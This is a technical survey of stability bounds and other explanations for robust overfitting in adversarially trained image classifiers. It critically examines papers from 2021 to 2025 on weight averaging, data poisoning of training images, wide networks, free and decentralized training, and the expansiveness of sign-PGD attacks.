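The 2022 paper proved that weight averaging halves the stability bound for convex losses, while the 2024 paper says that weight averaging has no guarantee of uniform stability. Both statements can be true because the 2024 paper calls an algorithm "uniformly stable" only if its bound falls to zero with more data at ordinary step sizes. The 2022 bound for the averaged parameters still contains an ε term that does not shrink as n grows. However, the 2022 bound is a theoretical guarantee, so the 2024 paper goes too far in saying that weight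 averaging lacks provable results.

### Splitting the gap into robust overfitting and sample size

Xiao and his co-authors split the robust gap into a robust overfitting term, T^q ε, and a sample complexity term, T^q/n. ME-A should remove the first term, but only more data can reduce the second.

They supported this with the AutoAttack results. Extra images added 7.5 to 7.6 points for both algorithms and both losses, and the gain from ME-A was nearly the same with and without extra images. The two gains therefore add up in these experiments. But the SGD baselines used early stopping, so the gain from ME-A does not measure the size of robust overfitting. The split also does not predict Wang and colleagues' finding that extra data alone can remove the late fall.

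In another experiment, they raised the share of extra images from 0 to 70% while training with ME-A. The robust gap shrank and robust test accuracy rose. Both results agree with the T^q/n term, but almost any theory of generalization would predict them.

The theory has trouble explaining the generalization gap that remains with ME-A. Its bound, T^q/n, is of the same order as the bound for standard training, yet standard training on the same 50,000 images generalizes far better. Xiao and colleagues raised this objection to Farnia and Ozdaglar's bound in 2022. It also applies to the ME-A bound unless L or the exponent q is much larger for the adversarial loss, and the paper did not measure either.

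### The toy experiment

The first experiment in the 2024 paper uses a small problem that the researchers describe as a perfect match for the theory. Each example z is drawn from a ten-dimensional standard Gaussian distribution, and the loss is h(θ, z) = ‖θ − z‖₁, the sum of the ten distances |θⱼ − zⱼ|. This is a ten-coordinate version of the earlier median problem. The researchers used between 10 and 100,000 examples and reported that the generalization gap quickly converged to zero under ME-A but not under SGD.

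The reported result for SGD is impossible if the plotted quantity is the generalization gap as the paper defines it. For one coordinate, let F be the true distribution function and F̂ the one estimated from the sample. For every value of θⱼ, the difference between the expected and the average training value of |θⱼ − zⱼ| is at most the area between the curves F and F̂. At each point x, the average difference between the curves is at most √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n). Integrating this for a standard Gaussian gives about 1.6/√n, so for all ten coordinates together

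E[ largest gap over all θ ] ≤ about 16/√n

With 100,000 examples the bound is about 0.05. It holds for every θ at once, so it applies to SGD's output after any number of steps, and it goes to zero as n grows. SGD's parameters could still be unstable here because the loss has kinks, but in ten dimensions that instability cannot produce a lasting gap.

The plot may instead show how far the test loss lies above the lowest possible loss. SGD with a constant step size keeps jumping back and forth across the medians, so its training and test losses stay above the minimum by an amount that depends on the step size and not on n. Averaging the parameters cancels most of these jumps, so ME-A would come much closer to the minimum. The plot would then show a difference in optimization error caused by averaging, and the experiment would give no evidence about generalization.

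## Bounds for particular data, networks and training procedures, 2024–2025

The stability bounds for SGD and ME-A depend on a few worst-case constants, such as L and L_z. Two datasets with the same constants get the same bound, even if one is much easier to learn. In 2024 and 2025, several groups derived bounds that use more information about the data, the network or the training procedure.

### Averaging over training sets

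Wang and colleagues made the bound depend on the data by averaging over training sets instead of taking the worst one. Their 2024 paper uses on-average stability, which requires that

E[ h(A(S), z) − h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z) ] ≤ κ for every i

Here z is a fresh example that replaces zᵢ in S⁽ⁱ⁾, and the expectation is over the training set, the fresh example and the algorithm's random choices. Averaged over i, the left-hand side equals the expected generalization gap, so any slack in the bound comes from estimating the left-hand side. Kuzborskij and Lampert used the same notion for standard training in 2018.

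The main theorems cover a single pass through the data, so T is at most n. For a convex loss and a constant step size α ≤ 1/β, the gap is at most

LηαT + (2LαT/n) · ((1 + √2)σ + 2√(ηL)) + 4L√(αrT)/n

where η = 2L_zε, as in the 2022 bound. The number σ measures how much the gradient varies from example to example, and r is the amount by which the population risk at the starting point exceeds the lowest possible risk. Data with consistent gradients and a good starting point both lower the bound.

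The corresponding 2022 bound of Xiao and colleagues is LηαT + 2L²αT/n. The new bound changes only the second term, which already shrinks with n. The ε term, LηαT, is the same in both bounds and does not shrink with more data. With the illustrative constants used earlier, the ε term is about 1,570 times as large as the second term, so even perfect knowledge of the data would lower the bound by less than 0.1%. Summing squared distances would reduce the ε term to order Lηα√T, which is still constant in n for one pass with α = 1/√n.

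For nonconvex losses, the theorem also assumes that the curvature of g (its matrix of second derivatives in θ) changes at a limited rate when the parameters or the input change. With step sizes of c/t, the bound is

((1 + 1/(cγ))/n) · (2cL² + ncηL)^(1/(1+cγ)) · (RT)^(cγ/(1+cγ))

This is the optimized 2022 bound with two replacements. R, the expected population risk of the trained network, replaces B, the largest possible loss. γ replaces β and is never larger than it. γ depends on the average curvature of the loss at the starting point, ε, σ and r.

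Wang and his co-authors state that for T ≈ n this bound falls like n^(−1/(1+cγ)), which holds when ε = 0. For a fixed positive ε and large n, however, the term ncηL dominates the first bracket and the powers of n cancel, so the ε term does not vanish in the nonconvex case either.

The theorem also requires very small steps, with c at most 1/(8(β ln T)²). For β = 1 and T = 50,000, c is at most about 0.001, and the step sizes sum to at most about 0.012. With L = 1, the parameters and the loss on any example therefore each change by at most about 0.012. The expected gap starts at zero, because the starting point does not depend on the data, so it cannot exceed about 0.024 at the end. With ε = 8/255, L_z = 1 and R = γ = 1, the theorem gives a weaker bound of about 0.06.

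A further theorem, the one relevant to robust overfitting, covers several passes over the training data with c ≤ 1/β. In this bound β replaces γ, so only R still depends on the data. In the group's experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, robust test accuracy rose for 100 epochs, then began to fall at the first drop in the learning rate.

### Training data altered to damage robustness

Wang and colleagues wanted a data-dependent bound mainly to study data poisoning, in which someone alters training examples to harm the models others train on them. They considered stability attacks, whose name is unrelated to algorithmic stability. These attacks shift each training image by at most ε′ so that a network adversarially trained on the altered images is not robust on the original distribution. One variant, hypocritical perturbation, changes each image in the direction that lowers the loss of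 a briefly trained network. A common explanation is that the new network learns easy clues to the labels that are present in the altered images but missing from clean ones.

Uniform stability gives the same bound before and after poisoning. Poisoned images are still permitted inputs, so the constants L, β and η do not change. In the data-dependent bounds, poisoning can change σ, r, R and the curvature at the starting point. If the poisoned data are easy to fit, R on the poisoned distribution is low and the bound falls. With cβ = 1, the multi-pass bound is proportional to √R, so a fall in R from 1.5 to 0.5 lowers it by 42%.

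The experiments used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255, ε′ = 8/255 and five kinds of poison. Wang and his co-authors poisoned the training and test images in the same way and measured the robust gap between them. The gap shrank under error-minimizing noise, a robust version of it, and hypocritical perturbation, the three attacks they describe as effective. On CIFAR-100, a larger poisoning budget for hypocritical perturbation reduced robust test accuracy and narrowed the gap on the poisoned data.

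These results agree with the bound, but they are weak evidence for it. The loss is never negative, so the gap R_D − R_S cannot exceed R_D. A low population risk on the poisoned data therefore guarantees a small gap without any stability theory. The researchers also do not report σ, r or the curvature at the starting point, which would distinguish this theory from the simpler explanation. For several of the attacks, they trained the network that generates the poison on the training and test images together, which makes the same patterns more likely to appear in both.

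### Wide two-layer networks

For a general nonconvex loss, the usual stability argument needs step sizes that shrink like c/t. Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, avoided this by analyzing one specific kind of network. It has a single hidden layer of m units and computes

f(x) = Σₛ aₛ φ(⟨wₛ, x⟩), with |aₛ| = 1/√m

Training changes the vectors wₛ and leaves the output weights aₛ fixed. The slope of the activation φ is at most 1 and changes at a rate of at most H, which excludes ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it. There are two classes, the loss is logistic, and every input, including attacked ones, has length at most C. The starting weights, the data distribution and the set of permitted perturbations can be anything. Earlier guarantees for adversarially trained networks often required, for example, that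 a linear classifier can nearly separate the classes.

The loss becomes closer to convex as the width m grows. When the weights change by v, each hidden unit differs from its linear approximation by at most H/2 times the squared change in its input. The output weights scale this by 1/√m, so the network differs from its linear approximation by at most HC²‖v‖²/(2√m). The logistic loss is convex and decreasing, and its slope is at most 1 in magnitude, so the standard loss becomes convex after adding (HC²/(2√m))‖θ‖². Taking the worst case over inputs preserves this property, as it did for weakly convex losses in the analysis of ME-A.

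Zhang and his co-authors then followed the nonsmooth argument of Bassily and colleagues for full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. Missing convexity can now multiply the squared distance between two runs by at most 1 + 2HC²α/√m per step. Over T steps this factor stays below e² if

m ≥ H²C⁴α²(T + 1)²

Under this condition, if every attack comes within Δ of the largest possible loss, the distance satisfies

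δ ≤ constant × ( Cα√T + CαT/n + √(ΔαT) )

With an exact attack, this is the bound that Xing and colleagues proved for convex losses, and it has the same weakness of not including ε. Zhang and colleagues handle standard training separately by dropping the term Cα√T.

### How early stopping enters, and how wide the network must be

Solving the width condition for T gives a limit on training time, T + 1 ≤ √m/(HC²α), and Zhang and colleagues interpret it as early stopping. Their second ingredient is a property of the logistic loss, whose slope is never larger than its value. A small shift in the parameters therefore changes a small loss only slightly, and

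E[R_D(θᵀ)] ≤ E[R_S(θᵀ)] / (1 − Cδ) whenever Cδ < 1

If Cδ is 0.1, the expected population loss is at most 11% above the expected training loss.

Now take a step size of order 1/(C²√T), a width of at least order T, and a T of at most order n² (and at most order 1/Δ²). For any choice of weights W and starting weights W₀,

min over t ≤ T of E[R_D(θᵗ)] ≤ 1.1 · R_D(W) + O( (C²‖W − W₀‖² + 1)/√T )

If a robust network lies close to the starting point, gradient descent passes through a network that is nearly as good. With T of order n², the extra loss is of order 1/n. The guarantee covers the best network along the path, which fits the practice of saving the best checkpoint. It justifies early stopping but does not explain robust overfitting, because it does not show that later networks are worse.

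The required width is far larger than that of networks used in practice. A CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1 has a squared length of up to 3,072. With H = 1 and α = 0.1, training for 100 steps requires about 960 million hidden units. The widest layers of a WRN-28-10 have 640 channels, and a width of m = 640 is too small for even one step. In practice, networks are trained for about 39,000 steps at that step size before it is first reduced.

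A smaller step size α relaxes the condition on each step, but training then takes more steps. The full theorem contains the penalty 2‖W − W₀‖²/(αT). If the nearest robust network is at distance 1 from W₀, αT must be at least 2.9 to bring the penalty below 0.69, the loss of a two-class classifier that guesses. The width m must then be at least 79 million, whatever the step size. Reaching the rate 1/n on CIFAR-10 would take about 2.5 billion steps, each a full pass through the data, and a width of the same order.

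A related difficulty is that, from a random start, the theorem's guarantee is useful mainly for networks close to the lazy training regime, in which a network behaves almost linearly in its weights around its starting point. The analysis does not assume this regime, but the width condition implies that, between W₀ and W, the network departs from its linear approximation by at most a quarter of the penalty. When the penalty is small, W is therefore close to the lazy regime. The paper cites a 2022 result that adversarial robustness is at odds with lazy training. The objection is weaker for a pretrained starting point, which the theorem allows.

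Once the condition holds, widening the network further does not remove the term Cα√T. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect wider networks to avoid robust overfitting, and Rice and colleagues found that robust test accuracy fell after its peak at every width they tried.

Zhang and his co-authors also analyze SGD, but with a fresh example at every step. They use the online-to-batch argument, which does not cover repeated passes over the data.

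### What Moreau smoothing adds

The same paper analyzes gradient descent on the Moreau envelope of the training loss, the idea behind ME-A. If each inner problem comes within Δ′ of its minimum value, the distance between two runs is at most of order

CαT/n + αT√(pΔ′)

where p is the penalty strength. The α√T term disappears. The outer step size can also stay constant, whereas the 2024 theorem for ME-A on weakly convex losses needs steps that shrink like 1/t. This is possible because the loss of a wide network is so close to convex.

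However, the better stability does not improve the final guarantee. The envelope lies below the true training loss by up to about C²/p, so p has to be large, and the step size can be at most 1/p. With the paper's choice α = 1/p of order 1/(C²√T), the bound on the population loss has the same form and rate as for ordinary gradient descent. This choice gives the proximal point method, which performed about as well as SGD in the ME-A experiments.

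Smoothing also takes more computation, because each outer step involves solving a min-max problem. Running for n² steps requires an inner error Δ′ of order n⁻³, or about 10⁻¹⁴ for CIFAR-10. The paper contains no experiments.

### Free adversarial training

Seven-step PGD training needs eight passes through the network for every weight update, seven for the attack and one for the weights. Free adversarial training avoids most of this computation by updating the weights and the perturbation together, using gradients from the same backward pass. It repeats this update several times on the same batch, starting each time from the previous perturbation.

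Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, used stability to compare how well free adversarial training and ordinary PGD training generalize. Farnia and Ozdaglar had earlier shown that simultaneous updates can be more stable than full maximization.

A short calculation shows why one would expect this. Suppose the input gradient of g changes by at most β times the change in the parameters plus β times the change in the input. Two runs have parameters δ apart and perturbations d apart, and each takes an ascent step of size s on the same image. Their new perturbations are at most

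d + sβ(δ + d)

apart (projecting back into the permitted range cannot increase this). If δ and d are tiny, the perturbations stay close together. The exact worst-case input, by contrast, can jump, which is the source of the ε term in the 2022 bound.

This argument has two limits. First, the result of a fixed number of gradient steps from a fixed starting point also changes without jumps, so PGD partly shares this advantage, although each additional step can multiply the difference by 1 + sβ. Second, the calculation applies to steps proportional to the gradient, while the usual attack uses only the gradient's signs, which can flip after a tiny change.

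Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that free adversarial training could lead to a smaller gap between training and test performance than the other method over a similar number of iterations. Zhang and colleagues summarize this result as better stability for a variant that attacks with a single gradient step. A smaller gap alone doesn't show that free training remedies robust overfitting, because a weaker attack can also shrink the gap by leaving the network less well fitted to strong attacks on the training images. It is more useful to compare robust test accuracy at the best and last checkpoints under the same strong attack.

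### Training spread over many agents

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the 2022 bound to decentralized training, where K agents each hold N examples and never pool them. At every step, each agent attacks one of its own examples, takes a gradient step on the result, and then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours in a communication network. (The word "diffusion" refers to this exchange and has nothing to do with image generators.)

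For convex losses and step sizes of at most 1/β, the gap for every agent is at most

2L(L_zε + L/(KN)) · Σₜ αₜ

With n = KN, this is the 2022 bound. Averaging parameters with neighbours cannot increase the average distance between two runs, and a replaced example affects only one agent's gradient step. Adding agents reduces the L/(KN) term but does not change the ε term. Hosseini and colleagues combine the bound with an optimization error of order 1/(αT) + α and recommend early stopping, as Xiao and colleagues did for a single learner.

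The bound does not depend on the structure of the communication network and is the same for agents that never communicate. This is because the gap is measured over the data of all agents together. An isolated agent's parameters do not depend on the other agents' examples, so those examples contribute no gap on average.

The simulations used logistic regression with 10 agents, 10 examples per agent and 200 features. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels, limited the attack in ℓ2 norm and repeated each setting 15 times. The robust gap grew with ε and with T, as the bound predicts. The gap was smaller when all agents communicated with each other than when they worked alone, a difference the bound does not capture.

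The simulations do not test the mechanism behind the bound. Under ℓ2 attacks, a linear classifier's only kink is at θ = 0, so the gradient jumps that the ε term allows for are absent along most of the training path. The simulations also used a step size of 0.03, which is larger than the theorem permits. The inputs have an average squared length of about 400, so β is at least about 100 and the largest permitted step is about 0.01.

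### Worst-case and random perturbations

Some applications need a network to withstand random disturbances rather than a deliberate attacker. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction stays correct when the input is randomly perturbed. Methods that train for it minimize a statistic of the loss over random perturbations, such as its average or its average over the worst few per cent.

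Stability theory predicts a difference between average-loss and worst-case training. If training minimizes the average loss over perturbations whose distribution does not depend on θ, two runs that share their random choices add the same perturbation to the same image, so the gradient does not jump as θ changes. For a smooth convex g, the bound on the generalization gap is therefore the same as in standard training, without the term LηαT that worst-case training adds.

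Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods on 7 datasets and 10 architectures, with 229 trained models in all. Their theorem for adversarial training with cross-entropy loss and step sizes of c/t bounds the gap by

1/n + (2L² + nLη)T / (β(n − 1))

This is the nonconvex 2022 theorem for a loss with values between 0 and 1, except that η is L plus a multiple of ε rather than proportional to ε. Without an attack (ε = 0), the bound still contains a term of order L²T/β that does not shrink with more data, so it does not match the bound for standard training. The bound alone therefore does not show that the attack causes the larger gap.

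As expected, adversarial training had a larger measured generalization error and lower clean accuracy than the methods designed for random perturbations. But in most cases its networks were more robust on new data, to random perturbations as well as worst-case ones, so choosing a training method by its stability bound would often have given the less robust network.

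## The attack itself as a source of instability, 2025

The 2022 bound depends on the attack only through its budget ε, because the proof allows an attacked image to move anywhere in the permitted range whenever the parameters change. Tian and Mao noted that this gives the same constant η for every attack with that budget, even one whose output hardly changes with the parameters. The bound therefore cannot explain why two attacks with the same budget lead to different amounts of overfitting. Tian and Mao's 2025 analysis instead measures how far the image produced by a particular attack moves when the parameters change.

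The assumptions concern only the standard loss g. They include the 2022 conditions, with constants L and β for changes in the parameters and L_z for changes in the input, and add that g itself changes by at most L_x times the change in the input. All distances are Euclidean, although the attack budget limits the change to each coordinate. Two attacked versions of an image can differ by up to 2ε in each of its d coordinates, so they are at most 2ε√d apart. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this bound is about 3.5.

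### Separate attacks for training and evaluation

An attack J turns the parameters θ and an example z into an attacked example J(θ, z). It defines a loss of its own:

g_J(θ, z) = g(θ, J(θ, z))

g_J equals the adversarial loss h if J always finds the worst permitted input, and equals g if J changes nothing. The training algorithm uses an attack π, which may differ from J.

Separating the two fits practice better than a theory of the exact worst case does. Tian and Mao's network, trained with 3-step PGD, overfitted when tested against the same 3-step attack, which approximates the true maximum poorly. The set-up also covers adversarially trained networks tested on clean images. The proof that stability bounds the generalization gap holds for any loss, including g_J.

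### Expansiveness and its threshold

The expansiveness of an attack J, with threshold c, is

q_c(J) = sup ‖J(θ, z) − J(φ, z)‖ / ‖θ − φ‖ over all z and all θ, φ with ‖θ − φ‖ > c

(This c is unrelated to the step sizes c/t in the earlier bounds.) With c = 0, this is the ordinary Lipschitz constant of the attack, which is infinite for sign-PGD. Against a linear classifier, for example, the attack on xⱼ reverses when θⱼ changes sign. If θⱼ is 0.001 in one run and −0.001 in the other, the attacked images differ by 2ε, or about 0.063, and the ratio is about 31. If θⱼ is ±0.00001, the images differ by the same amount, and the ratio is about 3,100.

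The threshold excludes pairs of parameters that are very close together, so the ratio is at most 2ε√d/c. Tian and Mao justify the threshold by noting that extremely small changes in the parameters do not arise in practice. But the limit may still be large, for example about 350 on CIFAR-10 with c = 0.01.

Smoother attacks do not need a threshold. Suppose PGD takes K steps of size s and applies a function G to each coordinate of the input gradient before each step. The sign function gives sign-PGD, and G(x) = x gives raw-gradient PGD. If the slope of G is at most a, a change in the parameters alters one attack step by at most saL_z times that change. Any difference that already exists between the two attacked images grows by a factor of at most 1 + saβ_x, where β_x limits how fast the input gradient changes with the input. Adding up the steps gives

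q_c ≤ saL_z · Σ (1 + saβ_x)^i, with i from 0 to K − 1

for every c.

### How the sample size enters the bound

Consider two training runs at distance δ that draw the same example. Their updates differ because the parameters differ and because the attacked images differ. The first cause multiplies the distance by at most 1 + αβ. The second adds at most αL_z times the distance between the attacked images, which is at most q_c(π)δ. Including the steps on the differing example gives

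E[δ_{t+1}] ≤ (1 + αβ + αL_z q_c(π)) E[δ_t] + 2αL/n

In the analysis of Xiao and colleagues, the attack adds a fixed αη at every step, and the data-dependent bounds of Wang and colleagues keep that term. In the new recursion, however, the attack contributes nothing while the two runs coincide. Once the differing example separates them, the attack only magnifies that separation, so every term contains 1/n.

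For step sizes of at most 1/β, this gives

E[δ_T] ≤ (2L/(nβ)) · Σ (2 + L_z q_c(π)/β)^t, with t from 0 to T

The threshold c in this theorem is the smallest nonzero distance between the two runs at any step, over all random choices. Tian and Mao acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic. The theorem treats c as a constant, but c can be very small when the replacement example is nearly identical to the original, and then q_c(π) may be very large.

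To move from parameters to loss, they use a second threshold c*, which they can choose freely. Let Q(c*) be the probability that the two runs end less than c* apart, for the pair of training sets where the difference in loss is largest. Their stability lemma is

κ ≤ (L + L_x q_{c*}(J)) · δ + 2ε√d · L_x Q(c*)

where δ is now the largest expected distance between the final parameters. If the runs end farther apart than c*, expansiveness limits the distance between the attacked test images. If they end closer together, the lemma assumes the maximum distance, 2ε√d. Substituting the bound on E[δ_T] for δ gives the main theorem, a bound on the generalization gap measured with attack J.

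### Why sign-PGD leaves a constant

If the evaluation attack J has bounded expansiveness at every threshold, c* can be zero. The distance between two runs cannot be negative, so Q(c*) = 0 and the last term disappears. For a fixed number of steps, the rest falls like 1/n. This holds for evaluation on clean images, with raw-gradient PGD, or with a smoothed version of sign-PGD, regardless of the attack used in training.

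Evaluation with sign-PGD places conflicting demands on c*. The threshold must be far below the typical distance between the runs to make Q(c*) small. But for sign-PGD the lemma's first term contains 2ε√d · δ/c*, which is small only if c* is far above that distance. Suppose the final parameters of any two runs are always less than B apart. Then for large n, Tian and Mao bound the gap by

(1 − δ/B) · 2L_x ε√d

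plus an arbitrarily small number. With L_x = 1 on CIFAR-10, the constant 2L_xε√d is about 3.5, which exceeds the loss of uniform guessing among ten classes (2.3). They caution that the true gap may still vanish with more data.

An elementary argument gives a constant half as large. An attack within the budget changes the loss on any example by at most L_xε√d. If the attack never lowers the loss, the gap under attack exceeds the gap on clean images by at most this amount, and the clean gap vanishes by the main theorem. The constant therefore reflects how much any attack with that budget could raise the loss, rather than a special property of the sign function.

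The same argument casts doubt on Tian and Mao's interpretation of the factor 1 − δ/B. Their bound rises as the runs become more stable, so they describe a tension between stability on one side and ε and d on the other. The elementary bound, L_xε√d + Lδ, falls as stability improves, so the tension comes from the proof.

### Growth with the number of steps

The bound shrinks with n but grows exponentially in T. With all constants equal to 1 and n = 50,000, the bound on the parameter distance passes 1 after about 15 steps, even if the training attack does nothing (q_c(π) = 0). It grows this fast because the theorem allows steps as large as 1/β, which make the base of the exponential 2. After one epoch of 391 batches, the bound exceeds 10¹¹³.

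With the same constants and ε = 8/255, the nonconvex 2022 bound passes 1 after a similar number of steps. But it grows only linearly, to about 25 after 391 steps, partly because it assumes step sizes that shrink like 1/t. With step sizes of a/t, Tian and Mao's recursion would also give slower growth, of order T^(a(β + L_z q_c(π)))/n.

For the bound to fall as n grows, the number of steps T must also stay fixed. If the number of epochs is fixed instead, T is proportional to n and the bound grows exponentially with the amount of data. The runs with generated images kept T fixed, and their results agree with the direction of the new bound.

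Convexity helps less than one might expect. If g is convex in θ, the base of the powers is 1 + L_z q_c(π)/β, and without an attack the bound matches the one of Hardt and colleagues up to constants. With even a mildly expansive attack the growth is still exponential, however small the step size. If g is also μ-strongly convex and q_c(π) is below μ/(2L_z), the distance stays below

4L / (n(μ − 2L_z q_c(π)))

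for any number of steps. Here the new bound improves clearly on the 2022 bound, which leaves a term in ε even under strong convexity. For sign-PGD on CIFAR-10, however, the limit 2ε√d/c guarantees the condition on q_c(π) only if c is above about 7 (with μ = L_z = 1). Two runs that differ at all would then always have to be more than 7 apart.

Tian and Mao say the main limitation of their work is that it relies on upper bounds, which may be inadequate to explain poor generalization. Their case that expansiveness causes robust overfitting therefore depends on their experiments.

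### Replacing the sign function

In their experiments, Tian and Mao replaced the sign function in PGD with tanh(γx), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Its maximum slope is γ, so the curve rises gradually when γ is small and comes close to the sign function when γ is large. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. They followed the 200-epoch schedule of Rice and colleagues, with ε = 8/255 and 10 attack steps.

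With γ = 10⁵ on CIFAR-10, test error under the training attack rose after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, while training error kept falling. With γ = 10, test error did not rise. Across five values of γ from 1 to 10⁵, the final gap between training and test error narrowed as γ fell, whether the images were clean, attacked with the same tanh-PGD, or attacked with sign-PGD. The researchers report similar trends on SVHN and CIFAR-100. Raw-gradient PGD also kept the gap small throughout training on CIFAR-10.

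These results agree with the theory, but the softer attacks were also weaker. Networks trained with a low γ misclassified many training images under sign-PGD, and networks trained with raw-gradient PGD did so throughout training. Tian and Mao concluded that the sign function strengthens the attack but worsens generalization.

Much of the weakness comes from the attack settings. All variants used the same step size, 2/255 on the CIFAR datasets. To move a colour value from its original level to the edge of the range in 10 steps, G must average at least 0.4 in one direction. The table shows the size of the constant gradient this requires and the expansiveness bound for L_z = β_x = 1.

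| Function G | Gradient needed to reach the edge | Bound on expansiveness |
|---|---|---|
| x (raw gradient) | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| tanh(10x) | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| tanh(100x) | 0.004 | 330 |
| tanh(1,000x) | 0.0004 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| tanh(100,000x) | 0.000004 | 9 × 10²⁸ |

Input gradients are usually small. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) searched for the best step size for raw-gradient attacks among values from 1 to 30,000 or more. The smallest is 127 times the step Tian and Mao used. This comparison assumes that both groups scaled the loss the same way, which matters for raw gradients but not for their signs. Training with such a small raw-gradient step as Tian and Mao's is probably close to standard training, which would explain both the small gap and the failure under sign-PGD.

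### Is the gap smaller because the attack is easier?

Reducing γ has much the same effect as reducing ε, because it shrinks the perturbation on most images. The robust gap is known to narrow with a smaller budget, and the 2022 bound with a smaller effective ε would predict the same trend. Isolating the effect of expansiveness would require two attacks that raise the loss equally but differ in their sensitivity to the parameters. The published curves do not include this comparison, so they cannot show how much of the narrower gap comes from better stability and how much from an easier training problem.

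Yang and colleagues' results provide a partial control, because they tuned the step sizes of their raw-gradient attacks. One CIFAR-10 network had 43.19% robust accuracy against seven steps of sign-PGD and 44.54% against seven raw-gradient steps. They modified the raw-gradient attack to keep a running total of its steps and apply the limit ε only when computing the gradient and at the end. Robust accuracy against this version was 42.88%, so an attack without the sign function can be at least as strong as sign-PGD.

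They also trained networks with the modified attack and tested them under 10 steps of PGD. With 10 attack steps in training, robust accuracy rose from 38.15% to 47.16% for a ResNet, from 48.33% to 52.19% for a Wide ResNet and from 41.35% to 43.03% for a simple convolutional network. These gains suggest that dropping the sign function can help even if the attack stays strong. Low expansiveness is an unlikely explanation, because with a step size of 1 and unit constants the expansiveness bound is about 1,000 for the modified attack, against 1.1 for tanh-PGD with γ = 10. Yang and colleagues report one accuracy per network, without best and last checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the gains come from a reduction in robust overfitting.

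Tanh-PGD with a low γ has therefore not been shown to remedy robust overfitting. A remedy has to raise test accuracy under a strong attack, and Tian and Mao warned that high sign-PGD error on training images leads to high error on test images. They also suggested that the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training may be a side effect of the sign function, since clean test error fell as γ fell. But a weaker attack would also lower clean test error, because it makes training more like standard training.

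Using fewer attack steps involves a similar compromise. Tian (2025) extended the paper in a thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, and defined a robustness gap as the training loss under the worst-case attack minus the training loss under the attack used in training. The bounds on this gap fall as PGD takes more steps, but the expansiveness bound for smooth G rises. The sign function is not smooth, and its limit of 2ε√d/c is the same for any number of steps. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect short sign-PGD attacks to prevent overfitting, and the 3-step run overfitted.

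### Steepest ascent in other norms

Sign-PGD belongs to a family of attacks in which each step approximates the loss by a linear function and moves the image in the direction that raises this function most within a small ball. If the ball uses the ℓ∞ norm, the best move is along the sign of the gradient. With the ℓ2 norm, it is along the gradient divided by its length, and with the ℓ1 norm, it is along the single coordinate with the largest gradient. Tian and Mao trained networks with eight norms, from p = 1 to p = 8, and limited the total perturbation to ε per coordinate in every case. They gave the balls equal volume to make the steps comparable.

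On CIFAR-10, nearly all attacks with p ≥ 1.3 produced a generalization gap above 30 percentage points under the training attack. Test error rose during training for p = 2 and p = 6 but not for p = 1. The gap tended to grow with p. To explain this trend, the researchers proved that the slope of G_p, the function that defines each step, is at least 1/(r d^(1/p)) on gradients whose coordinates all have size at least r. This lower bound is d times as large for p = ∞ as for p = 1, and d is 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

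Setting the volumes equal cancels most of that difference, because the ℓ1 step is then about 1,130 times as long as the sign-PGD step, and expansiveness depends on the step size multiplied by the slope. The lower bound on that product is only about 2.7 times as large for sign-PGD as for the ℓ1 attack. Like sign-PGD, the ℓ1 attack is not smooth, because it jumps whenever the largest gradient moves to a different coordinate.

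A simpler explanation is that the ℓ1 attack hardly changes the image. Each step changes one colour value, so ten steps change at most 10 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the budget limits the change in each value to 8/255. The attacked images from two runs are therefore at most 2ε√10 apart, compared with 2ε√d for sign-PGD, so the attack has low expansiveness above any threshold mainly because it is weak. The ℓ2 attack is stronger, typically changing each colour value by about 1/255 per step, and it did lead to overfitting.

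The results for p = 2 agree with the earlier finding of Rice and colleagues that robust overfitting also occurs under ℓ2 attacks. These attacks usually divide the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, so the sign function is not necessary for robust overfitting.

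## Explanations of robust overfitting that do not use stability, 2021–2026

Tian and Mao could not tell whether their smoother attacks reduced overfitting because they were more stable or only because they were weaker. Other groups have explained robust overfitting without comparing two training runs. They ask what a network has to learn to fit attacked training images and why what it learns doesn't work on new ones.

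### Labels that no longer fit the attacked image

Adversarial training changes an image but keeps its label. Dong and colleagues argued that this introduces label noise. Suppose an attack makes a group of cat pictures so ambiguous that 10% of pictures that look like them would show dogs. The whole group is still labeled "cat", so about 10% of its labels are wrong.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on this noise when the attack targets a classifier that knows the true label probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ₀,

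share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(m/Λ) − ε²M/4 − √( log(2/δ₀) / (2n) )

q is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images. Λ limits how fast that probability changes with the input, and m and M are its smallest and largest curvature. When the attack budget ε is small, the noise grows with ε and with 1 − q, the ambiguity of the clean images. Most CIFAR-10 photographs have an obvious label, so q is probably close to 1 and the guaranteed noise is small. The meaning of an attacked image's true label is also unclear, since a person still sees a cat in a cat photograph perturbed by 8/255.

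The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Dong and his co-authors used an adversarially trained network to attack 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, then ran standard training on a new network with those fixed images. With a large attack budget such as 16/255, the new network overfitted markedly. It did not overfit when trained on the original images, or on images with Gaussian noise of up to 80/255.

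A frozen image does not change with the parameters being trained, so it cannot cause the gradient jumps behind the 2022 stability bound. The ε term in that bound is then zero, and so is the expansiveness of the attack in Tian and Mao's analysis. Overfitting on attacked images therefore does not require an attack that changes with the network. The jumps could still add to the overfitting in ordinary adversarial training, where the attack does change.

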